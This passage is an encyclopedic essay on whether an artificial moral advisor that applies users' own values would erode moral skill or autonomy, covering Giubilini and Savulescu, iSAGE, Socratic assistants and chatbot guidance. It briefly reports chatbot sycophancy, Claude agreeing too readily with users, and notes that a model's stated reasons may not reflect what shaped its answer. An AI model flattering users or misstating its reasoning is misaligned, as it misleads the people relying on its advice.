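# Moral deskilling and autonomy objections to Alberto Giubilini's artificial moral advisor

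## What the artificial moral advisor is and why its authors say it protects autonomy

An artificial moral advisor (AMA) is software that gives people moral advice. Two Oxford philosophers, Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu, proposed the design at the centre of the debate. Their AMA would tell users which of their options best fits their own moral values. It is one of many proposals for moral enhancement, meaning any intervention that aims to make people morally better. Many earlier proposals relied on drugs or genetic selection. Nobody has built the AMA, but critics argue that people who relied on one would lose moral skill through lack of practice, give up part of their self-government, become vulnerable to whoever controls the software, and become more set in any bad values they started with. The defence of the AMA starts from a claim about autonomy that depends on the details of the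 design.

### Falling short of one's own standards

Giubilini and Savulescu (2017), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor. The “Ideal Observer” Meets Artificial Intelligence*, begin with small failures to act on one's own values. (The paper came out online in December 2017 and in a 2018 journal volume, so most later authors date it to 2018.) A shopper who cares about animals wants eggs that are genuinely free range. She has neither the time nor the information to check at the shelf, so she goes by the pictures and colours on the box. There is nothing wrong with her values, but she often takes home eggs that conflict with them.

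The two philosophers trace such failures to three weaknesses. People are poor information processors because they miss relevant facts or misjudge the ones they have, as when fear of an outcome makes it seem more probable than it is. They are also poor moral judges who fail to stick to principles they consciously hold. For example, racist intuitions distort even committed egalitarians' judgments. Finally, they are poor moral agents because they may reach the right verdict but not act on it, owing to weakness of will or a bodily state such as low blood sugar. *Rage against the authority machines* (Landes, Voinea and Uszkai, 2024) illustrates each weakness with a case from charity. One donor has no idea how a charity spends the money. Another gives to a cause at home because it moves him, though the money would do more good elsewhere. A third person knows how charities spend money and where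 it would do more good, but still spends their spare money on frivolous things.

Governments do no better. Outbreaks of plague in Zaire and India in the 1990s led to military quarantines, while HIV, tuberculosis and malaria, which cause far more illness and death, did not.

### From declared values to ranked options

The AMA would work like a restaurant-finding app, which takes in information about a city, models it according to the user's criteria (near, cheap, decent food), runs a search and returns a result. Giubilini and Savulescu propose adding moral criteria, and they point to an American app from the Humane Eating Project that already found restaurants with vegan, vegetarian or humanely raised dishes.

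The AMA starts from the user's values, which it can get in several ways. Users may state them directly, such as animal welfare or fair pay for staff. But few people think of themselves as utilitarians or Kantians, and many could not write down their principles. The AMA could therefore ask them what they would find appropriate in various circumstances, store the answers and work out a set of rules. Users could also pick a ready-made version, such as a Catholic AMA with criteria supplied by a Catholic moral expert. In every version, a panel of experts would set limits, called moral filters, on the values the software accepts.

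The software then gathers the facts that are relevant to the user's values. For the egg buyer, it looks up how each producer keeps its hens. For a diner with the same concern, it checks which restaurants serve no meat, or only meat from non-intensive farms. For a diner who cares about social justice, it would look at wages instead. Where consequences matter to the user, it compares the options by estimating expected utility, the value of each possible outcome weighted by its probability. A strict utilitarian's AMA would consider nothing else, whereas a religious user's AMA would give that figure only the weight it has in the user's outlook. Finally, the software reports the option that best fits the user's values and ranks the others by how well they fit. The first diner might see a vegetarian restaurant at the top, a place with free-range meat below it and a steakhouse at the bottom, and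 would then choose among them.

The weighing of values is the least developed part of the proposal. Giubilini and Savulescu give no formula for trading a hen's welfare against a waiter's wage, and one of the systems they cite as a precedent, IBM's Watson, had trouble with this kind of weighing. Watson matched patients' symptoms against medical databases to suggest diagnoses and treatments. Liu, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Moral Advisors*, report that IBM shelved the project in 2020. Watson had given unsafe advice on cancer treatment, and because it used a single criterion, disease-free survival, it could not take account of what particular patients valued. Language models have since made it much easier to gather facts, but it is still unsettled how much each of a user's values should count when two of them conflict.

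### An ideal observer that takes instructions

The authors present the AMA as a working system with some, but not all, of the qualities of the "ideal observer", a figure that the American philosopher Roderick Firth described in 1952. Firth used the observer to explain what moral statements mean. On his theory, to call an act right is to say that an observer with certain ideal qualities would react to it in a certain way, for instance with approval. Philosophers have read David Hume and Adam Smith as holding similar views, though Jason Kawall describes Firth's as perhaps the best-known explicit defence.

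| Quality | Firth's ideal observer | The AMA |
|---|---|---|
| Omniscient | Knows every non-moral fact | Gathers the facts that the user's values make relevant |
| Omnipercipient | Pictures and uses all those facts at once | Processes more of the relevant facts at once than a person could |
| Disinterested | Favours no person or thing merely for being that one | The same, unless the user instructs it otherwise |
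| Dispassionate | Feels no emotion that could sway the verdict | Has no emotions, but may advise on which ones suit a situation |
| Consistent | Reacts alike to like cases | Returns the same advice for the same criteria, facts and request |
| Normal | Resembles an average person in all other respects | Is not a person; the person using it supplies the normality |

The first row explains the rest of the design. Firth could not limit his observer to the morally relevant facts, because he would then have needed a prior account of what is moral, which was what he was trying to define. A practical device cannot consider every fact, so it needs some test of relevance, and Giubilini and Savulescu take that test from the user.

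That choice means the AMA also lacks what Firth called absoluteness. An absolute observer's verdicts contain no hidden reference to anyone's point of view, such as "I believe" or "some people think". The AMA's verdicts always refer implicitly to the user's principles. When it tells a diner "you ought to go to that restaurant", the full statement is "if these are your principles, you ought to go to that restaurant". The user supplies the principles and the software works out what follows from them, so the AMA, unlike Firth's observer, does not settle what is right. A diner who dislikes the answer can follow it, ignore it or reconsider the principles that produced it.

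### The argument for autonomy

Moral autonomy means governing one's conduct by one's own values and reasons. Ignorance, bias and weakness of will keep people from doing so even when nobody interferes with them. The AMA would work from values its users have declared, adding only the facts and calculation they lacked, and users would remain free to disregard its advice. Giubilini and Savulescu argue that it would therefore respect users' autonomy, and would also enhance it because more of what they did would accord with what they believe. In their words, the AMA would let people "implement their own moral perspective in the best possible way", within the limits set by its filters.

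They add a point about means. An AMA stays outside the body, and people can take it up or leave it, as they do with a computer. Its users can also examine its advice as something separate from themselves, while a person whose dispositions a drug has altered must assess the change with the altered dispositions. (The authors admit that this advantage is partial, since users would judge the advice by the same criteria they had fed in.)

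Lara and Deckers (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, criticize the AMA on other grounds but accept that its users keep their autonomy at every stage, because the values are their own. How much they concede depends on what autonomy includes. Berber (2025), in *AI-Aided Moral Enhancement*, distinguishes freedom from coercion, freedom to do wrong, and authenticity, which means acting on one's own beliefs and values. The AMA does not restrict the first two, since a user can see it rank a steakhouse last and still book a table there. The argument is therefore about authenticity, understood as a match between conduct and declared values. It does not settle whether users must also understand why the advice follows from their values.

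Some passages of the 2017 paper give the AMA a role beyond applying the user's own principles. Giubilini and Savulescu reject relativism and hope the AMA would be a first step away from it, by suggesting other values, reporting what moral leaders chose in similar situations, and acting as an adviser and "perhaps even persuader". Software that persuades people to abandon their principles may be worth having, but it needs a different defence from software that helps them apply those principles.

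### The objections the paper answers

Giubilini and Savulescu reply to three objections. One is that the advice would often seem counterintuitive or too demanding, as when a utilitarian's AMA advises her to give away most of her income. They answer that this conflict would lead her to rethink her intuitions or her principles. Another is that an AMA that takes its values from the user would also serve a psychopath, which the moral filters are meant to prevent.

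The remaining objection is that the AMA neglects emotion, which many psychologists believe drives most moral judgment. The authors reply that emotions matter for the jobs they do, and that software could do two of these jobs better. Emotions stand in for reasoning people have no time for, and they draw attention to morally relevant features of a situation. Disgust, for example, can alert people to antisocial behaviour. But it also predicts condemnation of homosexuality, and the authors argue that in this case it need not track anything morally relevant. An AMA would do the reasoning itself and flag what matters by the user's own standards.

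They concede that the AMA could not take over everything. If judging an act right partly consists in approving of it, as Hume's followers hold, the user still has to do the approving. Emotions also supply motivation: people with certain kinds of brain damage know how they should behave but do not behave that way. To help with this, they suggest sensors that warn users of a distorting bodily state, such as low blood sugar before a difficult conversation. But a warning does not supply motivation, and as Liu and colleagues point out, the AMA gives people no incentive to follow its advice. It therefore offers least help with the last of the three weaknesses, the failure to act.

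Moral deskilling, the loss of moral skills because technology removes chances to practice them, is not on the list. If anything, the paper assumes the opposite, since it says in passing that the AMA's questions could help users grow morally.

### iSAGE, which infers the values

Giubilini and Savulescu, with three co-authors, changed the first step of the design in *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself* (Giubilini, Porsdam Mann et al., 2024). They object that earlier advisors treat a person's morality as fixed and known. Values change with experience, and people often learn what they value only by seeing what they choose. An environmentalist whose family lives a flight away may not know which commitment matters more to them until they have to decide whether to buy the ticket.

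The proposed iSAGE (individualized System for Applied Guidance in Ethics) is a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, trained further on material about one person. The user chooses the material, which could include written reflections on ethical topics, social media posts, answers to ethics questionnaires, transcripts of conversations about moral dilemmas, speech recordings and records of behaviour. Links to email, calendars, bank data or fitness trackers could keep the profile up to date, and the model could run on the user's own device to protect privacy.

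The model would infer the person's priorities, and how they have changed, from patterns in this record. A typical answer would say that someone who made the user's past choices ranks values x and y above z, and would therefore probably choose a over b. It would also give its confidence level, the factors it relied on and the weight given to each, so that users can dispute how it describes them. The paper's example is Alex, who cares about family and has taken a job with long hours and frequent travel. iSAGE detects from her calendar and email that her family visits are getting further apart, and suggests video calls before her next trips. It also points out that career has become more important to her relative to family over the past year, and leaves her to decide whether she wants that.

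The AMA derives what users ought to do from what they say they value, whereas iSAGE predicts what they would probably do from what they have done. Such a prediction is not yet advice, since Alex's record might show that she will skip the next visit without showing that she should. Users supply the "if" in the AMA's advice, but iSAGE writes it for them, and they can only accept or correct it. The reasons iSAGE states are therefore important to any claim about autonomy, but their accuracy is hard to guarantee. A language model generates its explanation as further text, and the proposal includes no method for checking that the listed factors shaped the answer.

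The evidence that any of this would work is indirect. In one experiment cited in the paper, language models judged people's preferences from short descriptions of them, and were right more than 80 per cent of the time when the models reported high confidence. The paper acknowledges that nobody had tested such abilities for moral guidance or self-knowledge. Lang's later *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?* (2025) argues that personalised advisors should reason with users rather than simply follow their record, and should confront them with mismatches between their stated values, the values they aspire to and their behaviour.

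### Three classes of advisor, and the chatbot

Lara and Deckers sort proposals by who does the moral thinking. In exhaustive enhancement, designers build a conception of morality into a machine and people follow its instructions. In auxiliary enhancement, the user supplies the values and the machine works out what they imply. Their own proposal, a Socratic assistant, starts with no list of values. It questions the user's reasoning by pointing out false factual premises, vague concepts and contradictions, while the user starts the deliberation and makes the final decision.

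The AMA is their main example of the auxiliary class, along with an earlier design by Savulescu and Hannah Maslen in which users rank values from a list. The AMA asks questions to collect the user's criteria, whereas a Socratic assistant would test them. iSAGE is harder to classify. Its authors set it apart from all three classes and say that it could complement or replace the others. Landes and colleagues, one of whom also co-wrote the iSAGE paper, group it with the Socratic systems because its purpose is to provoke reflection. That grouping fits its purpose, but in practice iSAGE is closer to the auxiliary class, since it works from the user's own values and its output includes advice on what to do.

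The general chatbots that people now consult fit none of the classes neatly. Berber knew of no tool built specifically for moral enhancement, and notes that ChatGPT can answer moral questions although its makers did not design it to. Such use is common. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) examined about 639,000 conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, and found that in roughly 6 per cent the user asked what to do in some personal matter. Ethics was one of nine topics, and health, careers, relationships and money made up three quarters of these requests, though many questions about relationships are surely also moral.

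A chatbot can answer without a declared set of moral criteria or a profile of the user's values. To improve Claude's advice on relationships, Anthropic had Claude write pairs of responses to invented scenarios, and a second copy of the model graded them against the constitution, the company's written account of how Claude should behave. The developer therefore sets the standard, as in exhaustive enhancement, although the constitution includes respect for users' autonomy and users don't have to follow the advice. Chatbots also lack the consistency that the AMA borrows from Firth. Claude gave sycophantic answers, agreeing too readily with the user, in 9 per cent of guidance conversations where the user did not push back and in 18 per cent where the user did. Later versions were less sycophantic, but an AMA would change its advice only if the user changed the criteria or the facts.

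People can type their principles into a chatbot and ask what follows from them, and the answer may look much like the AMA's. Most people who seek guidance from chatbots probably don't do this. Experiments on chatbot advice are the nearest available evidence about the AMA, but their subjects used chatbots that are not designed to work from the user's own principles, which is the feature on which the AMA's authors rest their case for autonomy.

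## Whether relying on the advisor would weaken moral skill

The worry that machines could weaken moral skill is older than the AMA. In 1974 Harry Braverman described how machinists' skills lost their value when factories adopted automated machine tools, a process that sociologists call deskilling. In *The Future of Military Virtue*, the philosopher Shannon Vallor (2013) asked whether drones and targeting software could similarly deskill soldiers morally by taking over decisions about the use of force.

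Moral skill is the practised ability to notice what matters morally in a situation, weigh it and act on it. Vallor, following Aristotle, thinks people acquire it by repetition. Someone becomes honest by telling the truth many times, at first with guidance, and eventually learns whom to tell, when and how much. An officer who merely approves or vetoes a machine's choice of target, perhaps in a fraction of a second, gets little of this practice. The officer would also be a poor supervisor, because judging whether to override a decision takes experience of making similar ones.

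Vallor did not think that technology always has this effect. She called deskilling "an empirical question that depends upon the particular context of use", and noted that computers freed many office workers from filing and copying for more demanding work. In *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age*, Vallor (2015) extended the argument to new media and social robots, and again allowed that technology could build moral skills as well as erode them. In her 2013 paper, she also suggested that AI software could give soldiers better information about the morally important features of a battlefield, or tell them how well their habits fit the norms of honour and restraint. The AMA and iSAGE would do similar jobs for civilians, so her original argument is not an outright objection to either.

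### The argument against the AMA

Lara and Deckers object that the AMA leaves its users too passive. After choosing their values, users only have to decide whether to accept the result. They need not understand how the advice follows from the values, and if the machine stopped working, their decisions might be little better than before they had it. Lara and Deckers' complaint is that users fail to gain skill, and they reserve the word "deskilling" for exhaustive systems, which supply the moral judgment themselves. Liu and colleagues, including Vallor, go further and say that AMA users might well lose skill too if the software removes the need to practice moral judgment.

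The full argument runs as follows:

1. People acquire and keep moral skill by practicing it.
2. The AMA does the work that would have been the practice.
3. Users accept its advice without working through the reasons.
4. Their moral skill therefore declines, or never develops.
5. This is a loss in itself, even if their conduct improves.

### Whether moral skill needs practice

If people could learn moral judgment from books, they could hand their decisions to an AMA and keep up their skill by reading. Vallor argues that ethics textbooks and articles on just war do not make anyone good at acting well, and she doubts that even simulators carry enough moral weight to do so. *Moral Skill and Artificial Intelligence*, an undated research proposal from Australian National University, treats the question as more open. It says that moral behaviour clearly takes practical wisdom, but that people can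 perhaps acquire skill in moral judgment purely intellectually. The researchers expected to argue that they cannot, because judgment requires sensitivity to what matters in a situation, and few people develop that without experience.

It is harder to say whether people must practice a moral skill on the same kind of decision they will need it for. Hovd (2023), in *Tools of war and virtue*, discusses one of Vallor's examples, the American helicopter pilot Hugh Thompson, who landed between fleeing villagers and advancing American troops during the 1968 My Lai massacre. Hovd doubts that Thompson owed his judgment mainly to war. His family valued integrity and denounced the racism around them, and he had been a boy scout and active in his church. One man's biography cannot show what caused his courage. But if moral skill carries over from one part of life to another, people could leave some decisions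 to a machine and stay in practice through the rest.

A narrow artificial moral advisor is less likely to weaken moral skill than a general one. Someone who uses it only for grocery shopping still has to make moral judgments about friends, colleagues and children. The 2017 design has no such limit, and someone who also consulted it about those relationships would have few chances left to practice.

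### Eggs and parents

What Giubilini and Savulescu's egg buyer lacks is information, and finding it takes time but very little moral judgment. If an AMA looks it up for her, the main thing she misses is practice at reading small print. (She may also miss some thought about which facts matter, such as whether hens need space more than they need fresh air.)

A woman who is offered a promotion abroad just as her father begins to need care has to work out what he needs and what he would want, what she can fairly ask of her brother, and whether paid help could replace her. Vallor, quoted by Landes and colleagues, says that moral action of this kind demands "considerable interpretive effort". If an AMA took in her values and ranked her options, it would do most of the thinking that exercises moral skill. It could instead just find out what care is available and what it costs, and leave the weighing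 to her.

The second premise is therefore weak for the examples Giubilini and Savulescu use to introduce the AMA, but strong for decisions in which values conflict. They have not worked out how to weigh conflicting values, so the AMA threatens moral skill most in the cases where its advice would be least dependable.

### Whether users would simply accept the advice

The Australian proposal cites research from the 1990s showing that people tend to defer to automated systems. It adds that AI systems often give verdicts without reasons, and describes a hypothetical high court replaced by an AI that issues rulings without opinions. Lawyers would learn to predict its rulings, and skill in legal reasoning would decline. This argument would apply less to an AMA that explained its rankings, provided users read the explanations.

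Liu and colleagues share the worry about deskilling, but they point out that people can also reject the advice, ignore it or ask someone else, rather than passively accept it. Attitudes to AI advice depend partly on whether a task seems mechanical or human, so deference to other automated systems may be a poor guide to how people would treat advice about their parents. Liu and colleagues expect users to accept advice that suits them and reject the rest. Such users would be less obedient than proponents of the deskilling argument assume, but they would still get little practice at moral judgment, because dismissing unwelcome advice can take as little thought as following it.

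### What the evidence shows about skill loss

No one has built the AMA yet, so evidence about its effects on users has to come from other tools, and mostly from other skills. Landes and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Dahmani and Bohbot, who found that habitual use of satellite navigation harms people's spatial memory when they have to find their own way. Ferdman (2025), in *AI deskilling is a structural problem*, cites studies linking heavy reliance on AI to weaker critical thinking, decision-making and analytical reasoning. She also cites medical research, including a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of colonoscopists who had worked with AI. In this research she finds reports of poorer diagnostic reasoning and clinical judgment, as well as declining ethical sensitivity and weaker moral judgment.

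There is also evidence that AI can improve skill. Landes and colleagues mention research on professional players of the board game Go, who played better after studying how AI programs play. These players still had to choose their own moves in competition, whereas a driver with a navigation app has no reason to learn the route.

These findings make it plausible that moral skill could decline in the same way, but they are little help in predicting how fast or how far. Remembering a route and reading a scan are narrow tasks with answers that researchers can check, whereas there is no agreed test of moral skill. People also exercise moral skill in conversations and quarrels, not just in the decisions they might take to an advisor, and this practice could protect it. But people may never notice that their moral judgment has become cruder, whereas a driver without the app soon discovers that she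 is lost.

The Australian researchers proposed a more direct experiment. Participants would make moral decisions themselves, make them with partial automation or leave them entirely to a machine, and would then get a chance to cheat on another task. If those who had left the decisions to the machine cheated more, it would suggest that delegation affects moral conduct. But a single laboratory session could detect only a passing effect, such as a weaker sense of responsibility, because losing a skill takes much longer.

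### Individuals or their surroundings

The argument so far concerns a single user who relies too heavily on a device. Hovd thinks this focus is mistaken, at least in the professions. He points out that Braverman was writing about power. The machinists' knowledge stayed in the factory but passed to managers and engineers, and the workers lost control of production. Hovd sees little ethical harm when knowledge moves in this way from professionals' intuitions into rules and well-designed equipment, as long as the institution keeps it. He worries instead that new technology may change what the institution is able to do.

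This is more reassuring for a hospital with an ethics committee than for the woman with the ailing father, because no institution preserves a family's knowledge of how to treat one another. If the AMA's users became less skilled, any skill that wasn't lost would pass to the designers and the experts who set its moral filters, who don't know her father.

Ferdman also looks beyond the individual, but her conclusion is less favourable to the AMA. She calls an environment "capacity-hostile" if it gives people few openings to develop basic human capacities and discourages them from seeking more. One of her examples of what such an environment invites is handing moral reasoning to an artificial moral advisor. On her view, a single labour-saving machine does no harm, and a washing machine, for example, frees people from drudgery. She worries about the effect of automating writing, planning, navigation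 and decisions all at once. People also learn skills from others who have them and value them. If enough people stop valuing careful moral judgment, the next generation will have fewer people to learn it from.

Giubilini and Savulescu stress that using the AMA is voluntary. If Ferdman is right, this protects moral skill less than it seems to, because even people who never use an AMA have to learn from people who do. Her argument depends on how widely people use such tools and what they do with the time they save. She accepts that an assistant does no damage if it frees its user to exercise the same capacities elsewhere.

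### Whether a skill that needs a device is still one's own

Some philosophers would question whether an AMA user has lost anything. *AI-Extended Moral Agency?* (Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues, 2025) discusses devices that become so closely involved in a person's thinking that person and device form one system. Its example is a taxi driver who always has her navigation app on. She has become very good at getting around the city with it but could hardly navigate without it. Whether she is a skilled navigator depends on whether the app counts as part of her equipment, as glasses do for a short-sighted driver.

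Gloria Andrada and Adam Carter bring the same issue to theories of know-how. They examine the view that knowing how to do something consists in being able to do it intentionally, not in knowing certain facts. On this view, a person who reliably acts well with an AMA's help might seem to know how to act well, since she can do it. *Smart Moral Technologies and Anti-Intellectualism about Abilities* (2025), a reply to Andrada and Carter, welcomes their list of questions about how an ability relates to the technology that supports it.

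If Giubilini and Savulescu adopted this defence, they would have to give up their argument that users can inspect the AMA's advice as something separate from themselves. The more separate the advice is, the harder it is to credit the user with the skill that produced it. The taxi driver is skilled at using her app, but that skill doesn't extend to checking its directions. Telakivi and colleagues themselves note the risk that such devices cause mental abilities to waste away.

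### Taking the advisor away

One way to test whether a moral skill belongs to the user or the device would be to remove the device. Landes and colleagues call this "decoupling" and argue that AMA users would fail the test, returning to their previous moral state because they had not learned why the advice was right. But that return would not be deskilling, which they define as becoming less competent than before. To show deskilling, researchers would have to find that former users did worse than they had before using an AMA. People who had grown up with an AMA would have no such earlier state, so researchers could compare them only with people who had grown up without one.

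The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge gave a reason to expect trouble at that moment. The Australian proposal applies to morality one of the "ironies of automation" she described in 1983: the better a machine handles routine cases, the less practice its operators get, and the more skill they need when it fails, because it fails on the hard cases. If an AMA dealt well with shopping and charity, users would get out of the habit of deciding, but they would still face the dilemmas its criteria could not settle. How serious this is depends on whether easy moral decisions prepare people for hard ones. The proposal assumes that they do, but buying eggs is probably poor training for deciding about a parent's care. The researchers suggest that automated systems could pass a random sample of decisions to people to keep them in practice. An AMA could do the same by sometimes asking users for their ranking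 before showing its own.

### Whether better conduct makes up for the loss

If moral skill declined but people behaved better, hens would suffer less, charities would get more of the money, and the donors' level of skill would not matter to the beneficiaries. Liu and colleagues accept that the AMA is least controversial for people who judge actions by their consequences. Vallor replies that people regret losing craft skills even when machines make goods that are just as useful, and she thinks moral skills matter far more. This comparison supports the claim that something valuable would be lost, but it does not show that the loss outweighs the gain to others. Vallor herself accepts that fewer civilian deaths would have to count in favour of autonomous weapons.

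The Australian proposal adds reasons to preserve moral skill that do not depend on its being valuable in itself. Moral norms change, and people need judgment to revise the systems that apply them. If an AMA works from last year's values, its user has to notice that they need changing. The researchers also suggest that respecting people may partly involve deliberating for oneself about actions that seriously affect them. A father might reasonably mind learning that his daughter had moved abroad because that option topped a list, even if it was the right choice.

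Vallor advised armies to automate only where human judgment is consistently and gravely inadequate, and to let people keep practicing their judgment everywhere else. Applied to the AMA, this advice would allow a lot of help with supply chains and charity accounts, but much less with family matters.

### Advisors that ask instead of telling

Another response is to change the advisor's design. Landes and colleagues distinguish authority machines, whose users take the advice on trust, from inspiration machines, which prompt users to see the point for themselves. They class the AMA as an authority machine because its users will trust advice based on their own values and may feel that their moral work is over once they have set it up.

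Which kind of machine it is depends on how the user treats the output, not on how the output is worded. A question like "Are you sure you want to order steak?" can be a verdict, while a flat statement can start someone thinking. Designers only partly control how users treat it. Users must find an inspiration machine credible enough to be worth the effort of thinking, but not so credible that they just obey. Landes and colleagues admit that this goes against the usual expectation that assistants should make life easier.

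Their preferred model is Lara and Deckers's Socratic assistant, which questions the user's reasoning. One forerunner was a teaching program about Dax Cowart, a burn victim who wanted his doctors to stop treating him. It showed students interviews with Cowart, his mother, his doctor and his lawyer, and asked them several times along the way whether to grant his wish. Lara (2021) defends the approach in *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement When We Could have a Socrates?*, arguing that AI should strengthen people's capacity to decide reflectively instead of steering their behaviour.

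Once users had made a moral decision, the assistant would do much the same job as the AMA by advising them on how best to carry it out. This narrows the contrast between the two, although the assistant's users would already have practiced the judgment. Lara and Deckers also expect people to trust the assistant more than they would trust human partners in discussion, which could lead them to defer to it, the outcome it is meant to avoid.

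Giubilini and colleagues have a different objection. They think that the assistant, by testing users' reasoning for logical and argumentative rigour, may implicitly favour cognitivism, the view that moral judgments express beliefs that can be true or false, and so leave too little room for emotion. If so, it would train people to argue about morality more than to notice what matters. The concern is fair, since the assistant's questions are mostly about definitions and contradictions, but the interviews in the Cowart program show that a teaching tool can also give users practice in paying attention to other people.

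Their own iSAGE paper mentions moral deskilling, but from a different cause. A user who thinks of herself as an environmentalist might learn from iSAGE that she has not lived up to that, lose confidence in her self-image and give up on the cause. The damage here comes from discouragement, not lack of practice. The paper also says that iSAGE, unlike exhaustive systems, lets people keep developing their moral reasoning instead of delegating it. Alex, whose new job keeps her from her family, does decide for herself what to do about it. But iSAGE detects the problem for her, and noticing such problems is part of moral skill. If she came to rely on its alerts, she could stay in practice at weighing her family against her career and still get worse at noticing when she needs to do so.

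## Whether following the advice is compatible with autonomy

A person can hand over a moral decision without losing any moral skill. Suppose the woman with the ailing father has excellent judgment but is too tired one evening to use it, so she lets an AMA decide whether she should take the job abroad. Doing this once will not weaken her judgment, but she might still wonder whether the decision was hers.

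Whether following the advice is compatible with autonomy depends on what autonomy requires. It might be enough that the user acts on her own values. She might also have to understand why those values favour one option over another, and it might matter whether anyone else controlled how she reached the answer. Giubilini and Savulescu's defence is mostly about values, which users declare and the software applies. They say less about understanding, beyond the hope that surprising advice will make people reflect, and almost nothing about who would own and run the software.

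### A snapshot of the user's values

Liu and colleagues doubt that declaring one's values is enough for an AMA user to be autonomous. They start from Kant's view that doing one's moral duty requires reasoning by which a person governs herself, and argue that someone who relies on a device for moral decisions lacks this reasoning. They consider an AMA user heteronomous, or governed from outside, because her advice comes from an all-knowing expert rather than from herself, and is based on a "transient and noisy snapshot" of her values.

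The snapshot of values that a user gives the advisor is transient because values change, sometimes overnight, as they might after someone watches the video of George Floyd's murder. Users could update their settings, but they might act on outdated advice before noticing the change. The snapshot is also noisy because people's moral judgments depend partly on the framing of the question. Liu and colleagues think people construct their values partly to suit the situation, so users could never enter their true values.

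These are good reasons to expect inaccurate advice, but advice can be inaccurate without undermining the user's autonomy. Someone who keeps a New Year's resolution in March also acts on a record of what she once valued, and we would not say that her January list governs her from outside. *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference* (Howell 2012) describes a more worrying case. A person with "moral amnesia" has forgotten her values but discovers that she used to believe abortion was wrong. It would be odd for her to adopt the belief again just because she once held it. Unlike the woman who keeps her resolution, she no longer sees the point of her earlier view. By this test, an old snapshot of users' values threatens their autonomy when they follow advice based on values they no longer recognise as theirs.

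### Sartre's young man

Liu and colleagues also borrow an example from Jean-Paul Sartre. A young man is torn between fighting in a war and staying with his mother, who lives only for him. He could ask a priest, but he already knows roughly what that priest will say, so he has partly chosen the answer by choosing the priest. He still has to decide whether to follow the advice. Liu and colleagues conclude that nobody can delegate a moral decision, or the responsibility for it, by asking for advice.

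The existentialist view that people cannot hand over their moral decisions is hard to reconcile with Liu and colleagues' charge of heteronomy, because it implies that AMA users have not handed theirs over. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the view complicates matters, but they don't resolve the tension. The two points are compatible only if they concern different things. Sartre's example is about responsibility, since the young man must answer for what he does even if the priest did all the thinking, whereas the Kantian charge is about who did the thinking. An AMA user could therefore be fully responsible for a decision whose grounds she could not state. But on this reading, Sartre's example shows only that users cannot blame the AMA for what they do, which is not a fault in the AMA.

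The example also depends on the young man knowing what kind of priest he is consulting. Someone who picks a Catholic AMA similarly knows its moral outlook. People who ask a general chatbot often have only a vague idea of its moral leanings, so choosing it commits them to much less.

### Whether good advice is redundant

Another of Liu and colleagues' arguments is that anyone who can use the AMA safely does not need it. To tell good moral advice from bad, users must already know what good moral advice is, and if they know that, the advice is largely redundant. (The argument adapts a puzzle from the ancient sceptic Sextus Empiricus, the problem of the criterion.)

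The egg buyer is a counterexample. If the AMA tells her which producers keep their hens in cramped sheds, she can immediately see that the advice is good, even though she could not have worked it out herself while shopping.

The argument is stronger when the advice supplies no new facts. If an AMA tells the daughter that her father's needs outweigh her career, she can check this only against her own judgment. Howell, writing about human advisers, suggests two ways to justify trusting such advice. People who judge one range of moral questions well can test an adviser on those and then trust the adviser on others. They can also take someone else's word that the adviser is reliable, as they do with scientists. Both methods would work less well for an AMA. Good advice about eggs is weak evidence that the AMA will advise her well about her father, and other people's experience shows only how well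 the software weighs their own values.

### Taking a moral verdict on trust

Philosophers disagree about whether there is anything wrong with moral deference, holding a moral belief on the authority of a source without grasping the reasons for it. Howell imagines an app called Google Morals that does for moral questions what Google Maps does for routes. To many people, relying on Google Morals seems worse than relying on Google Maps, even if the morals app is always right. He distinguishes several kinds of deference by what the person takes on trust.

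| Kind of deference | What the person takes on trust | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical | Non-moral facts | Believing that eating meat is wrong because a scientist knows how much animals suffer |
| Derivative | How her own values apply | Asking a priest who shares her values whether to lie to her parents about how good they were as parents |
| Derivative with ignorance | How her values apply, and which ones matter | Following the priest without knowing which of her values he used |
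| Foundational | The value itself | Adopting a new value because the priest said so |

Howell thinks empirical deference is unproblematic and that the other kinds get more troubling further down the table. The egg buyer's deference is empirical. The daughter's would be derivative, and Howell's description of the priest as "a sort of moral calculator" would fit the AMA equally well. Users of iSAGE who ignored its list of factors would be deferring with ignorance. A chatbot can lead people into foundational deference, because its developer has set standards that its users may not share.

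Critics of moral deference disagree about what is wrong with it. Alison Hills argued in 2009 that it can give people moral knowledge but not moral understanding. Someone who understands why an act is wrong can explain the reason in her own words and use it to reach the right verdict in a similar case. Someone who has only looked up the answer may be unable to do either.

Howell agrees that understanding matters but thinks it is not enough. He describes an ethicist, Sam, who has written one dissertation defending utilitarianism and another attacking it. Unable to choose, Sam asks Google Morals which view is true and adopts the answer. Sam can explain the resulting verdicts as well as anyone, but Howell has more admiration for Ursula, who explains herself badly but reliably does the right thing and has the appropriate feelings. He concludes that beliefs taken on trust tend to be cut off from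 the rest of a person's character. For example, someone who has learned from an app that she should give money away may give it but resent doing so.

Although Howell criticizes moral deference, he does not think it undermines autonomy. People can freely choose to defer, and they are still free to act on the answer or not. Everyone's actions depend on outside influences, so if that ruled out autonomy, nobody would be autonomous.

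Some philosophers defend moral deference outright. Paulina Sliwa argued in 2012 that moral testimony is no more problematic than testimony about anything else. David Enoch argues that if someone else is more likely to be right, refusing to defer can be reckless, because other people may suffer for the mistake. *A plea for moral deference* lists words that philosophers have used for the practice, including "off-putting" and "fishy", and rejects the consensus they reflect.

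The practical disagreement is smaller than this suggests, since Howell accepts that people often ought to defer. He claims that reaching the belief without deferring would have been better still. He also finds derivative deference less harmful than foundational deference because the verdict at least suits the person's values and feelings. So even this critic has a fairly mild complaint about the AMA, which is that its users would be poor at explaining their decisions and spotting contradictions in their own values.

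### Whether showing the reasons helps

If an AMA gave only a verdict, users could decide whether to trust it, but they could not find the step in its reasoning that they disagreed with. An obvious remedy is for the AMA to show its principles and the weight it gave each, as iSAGE is supposed to do.

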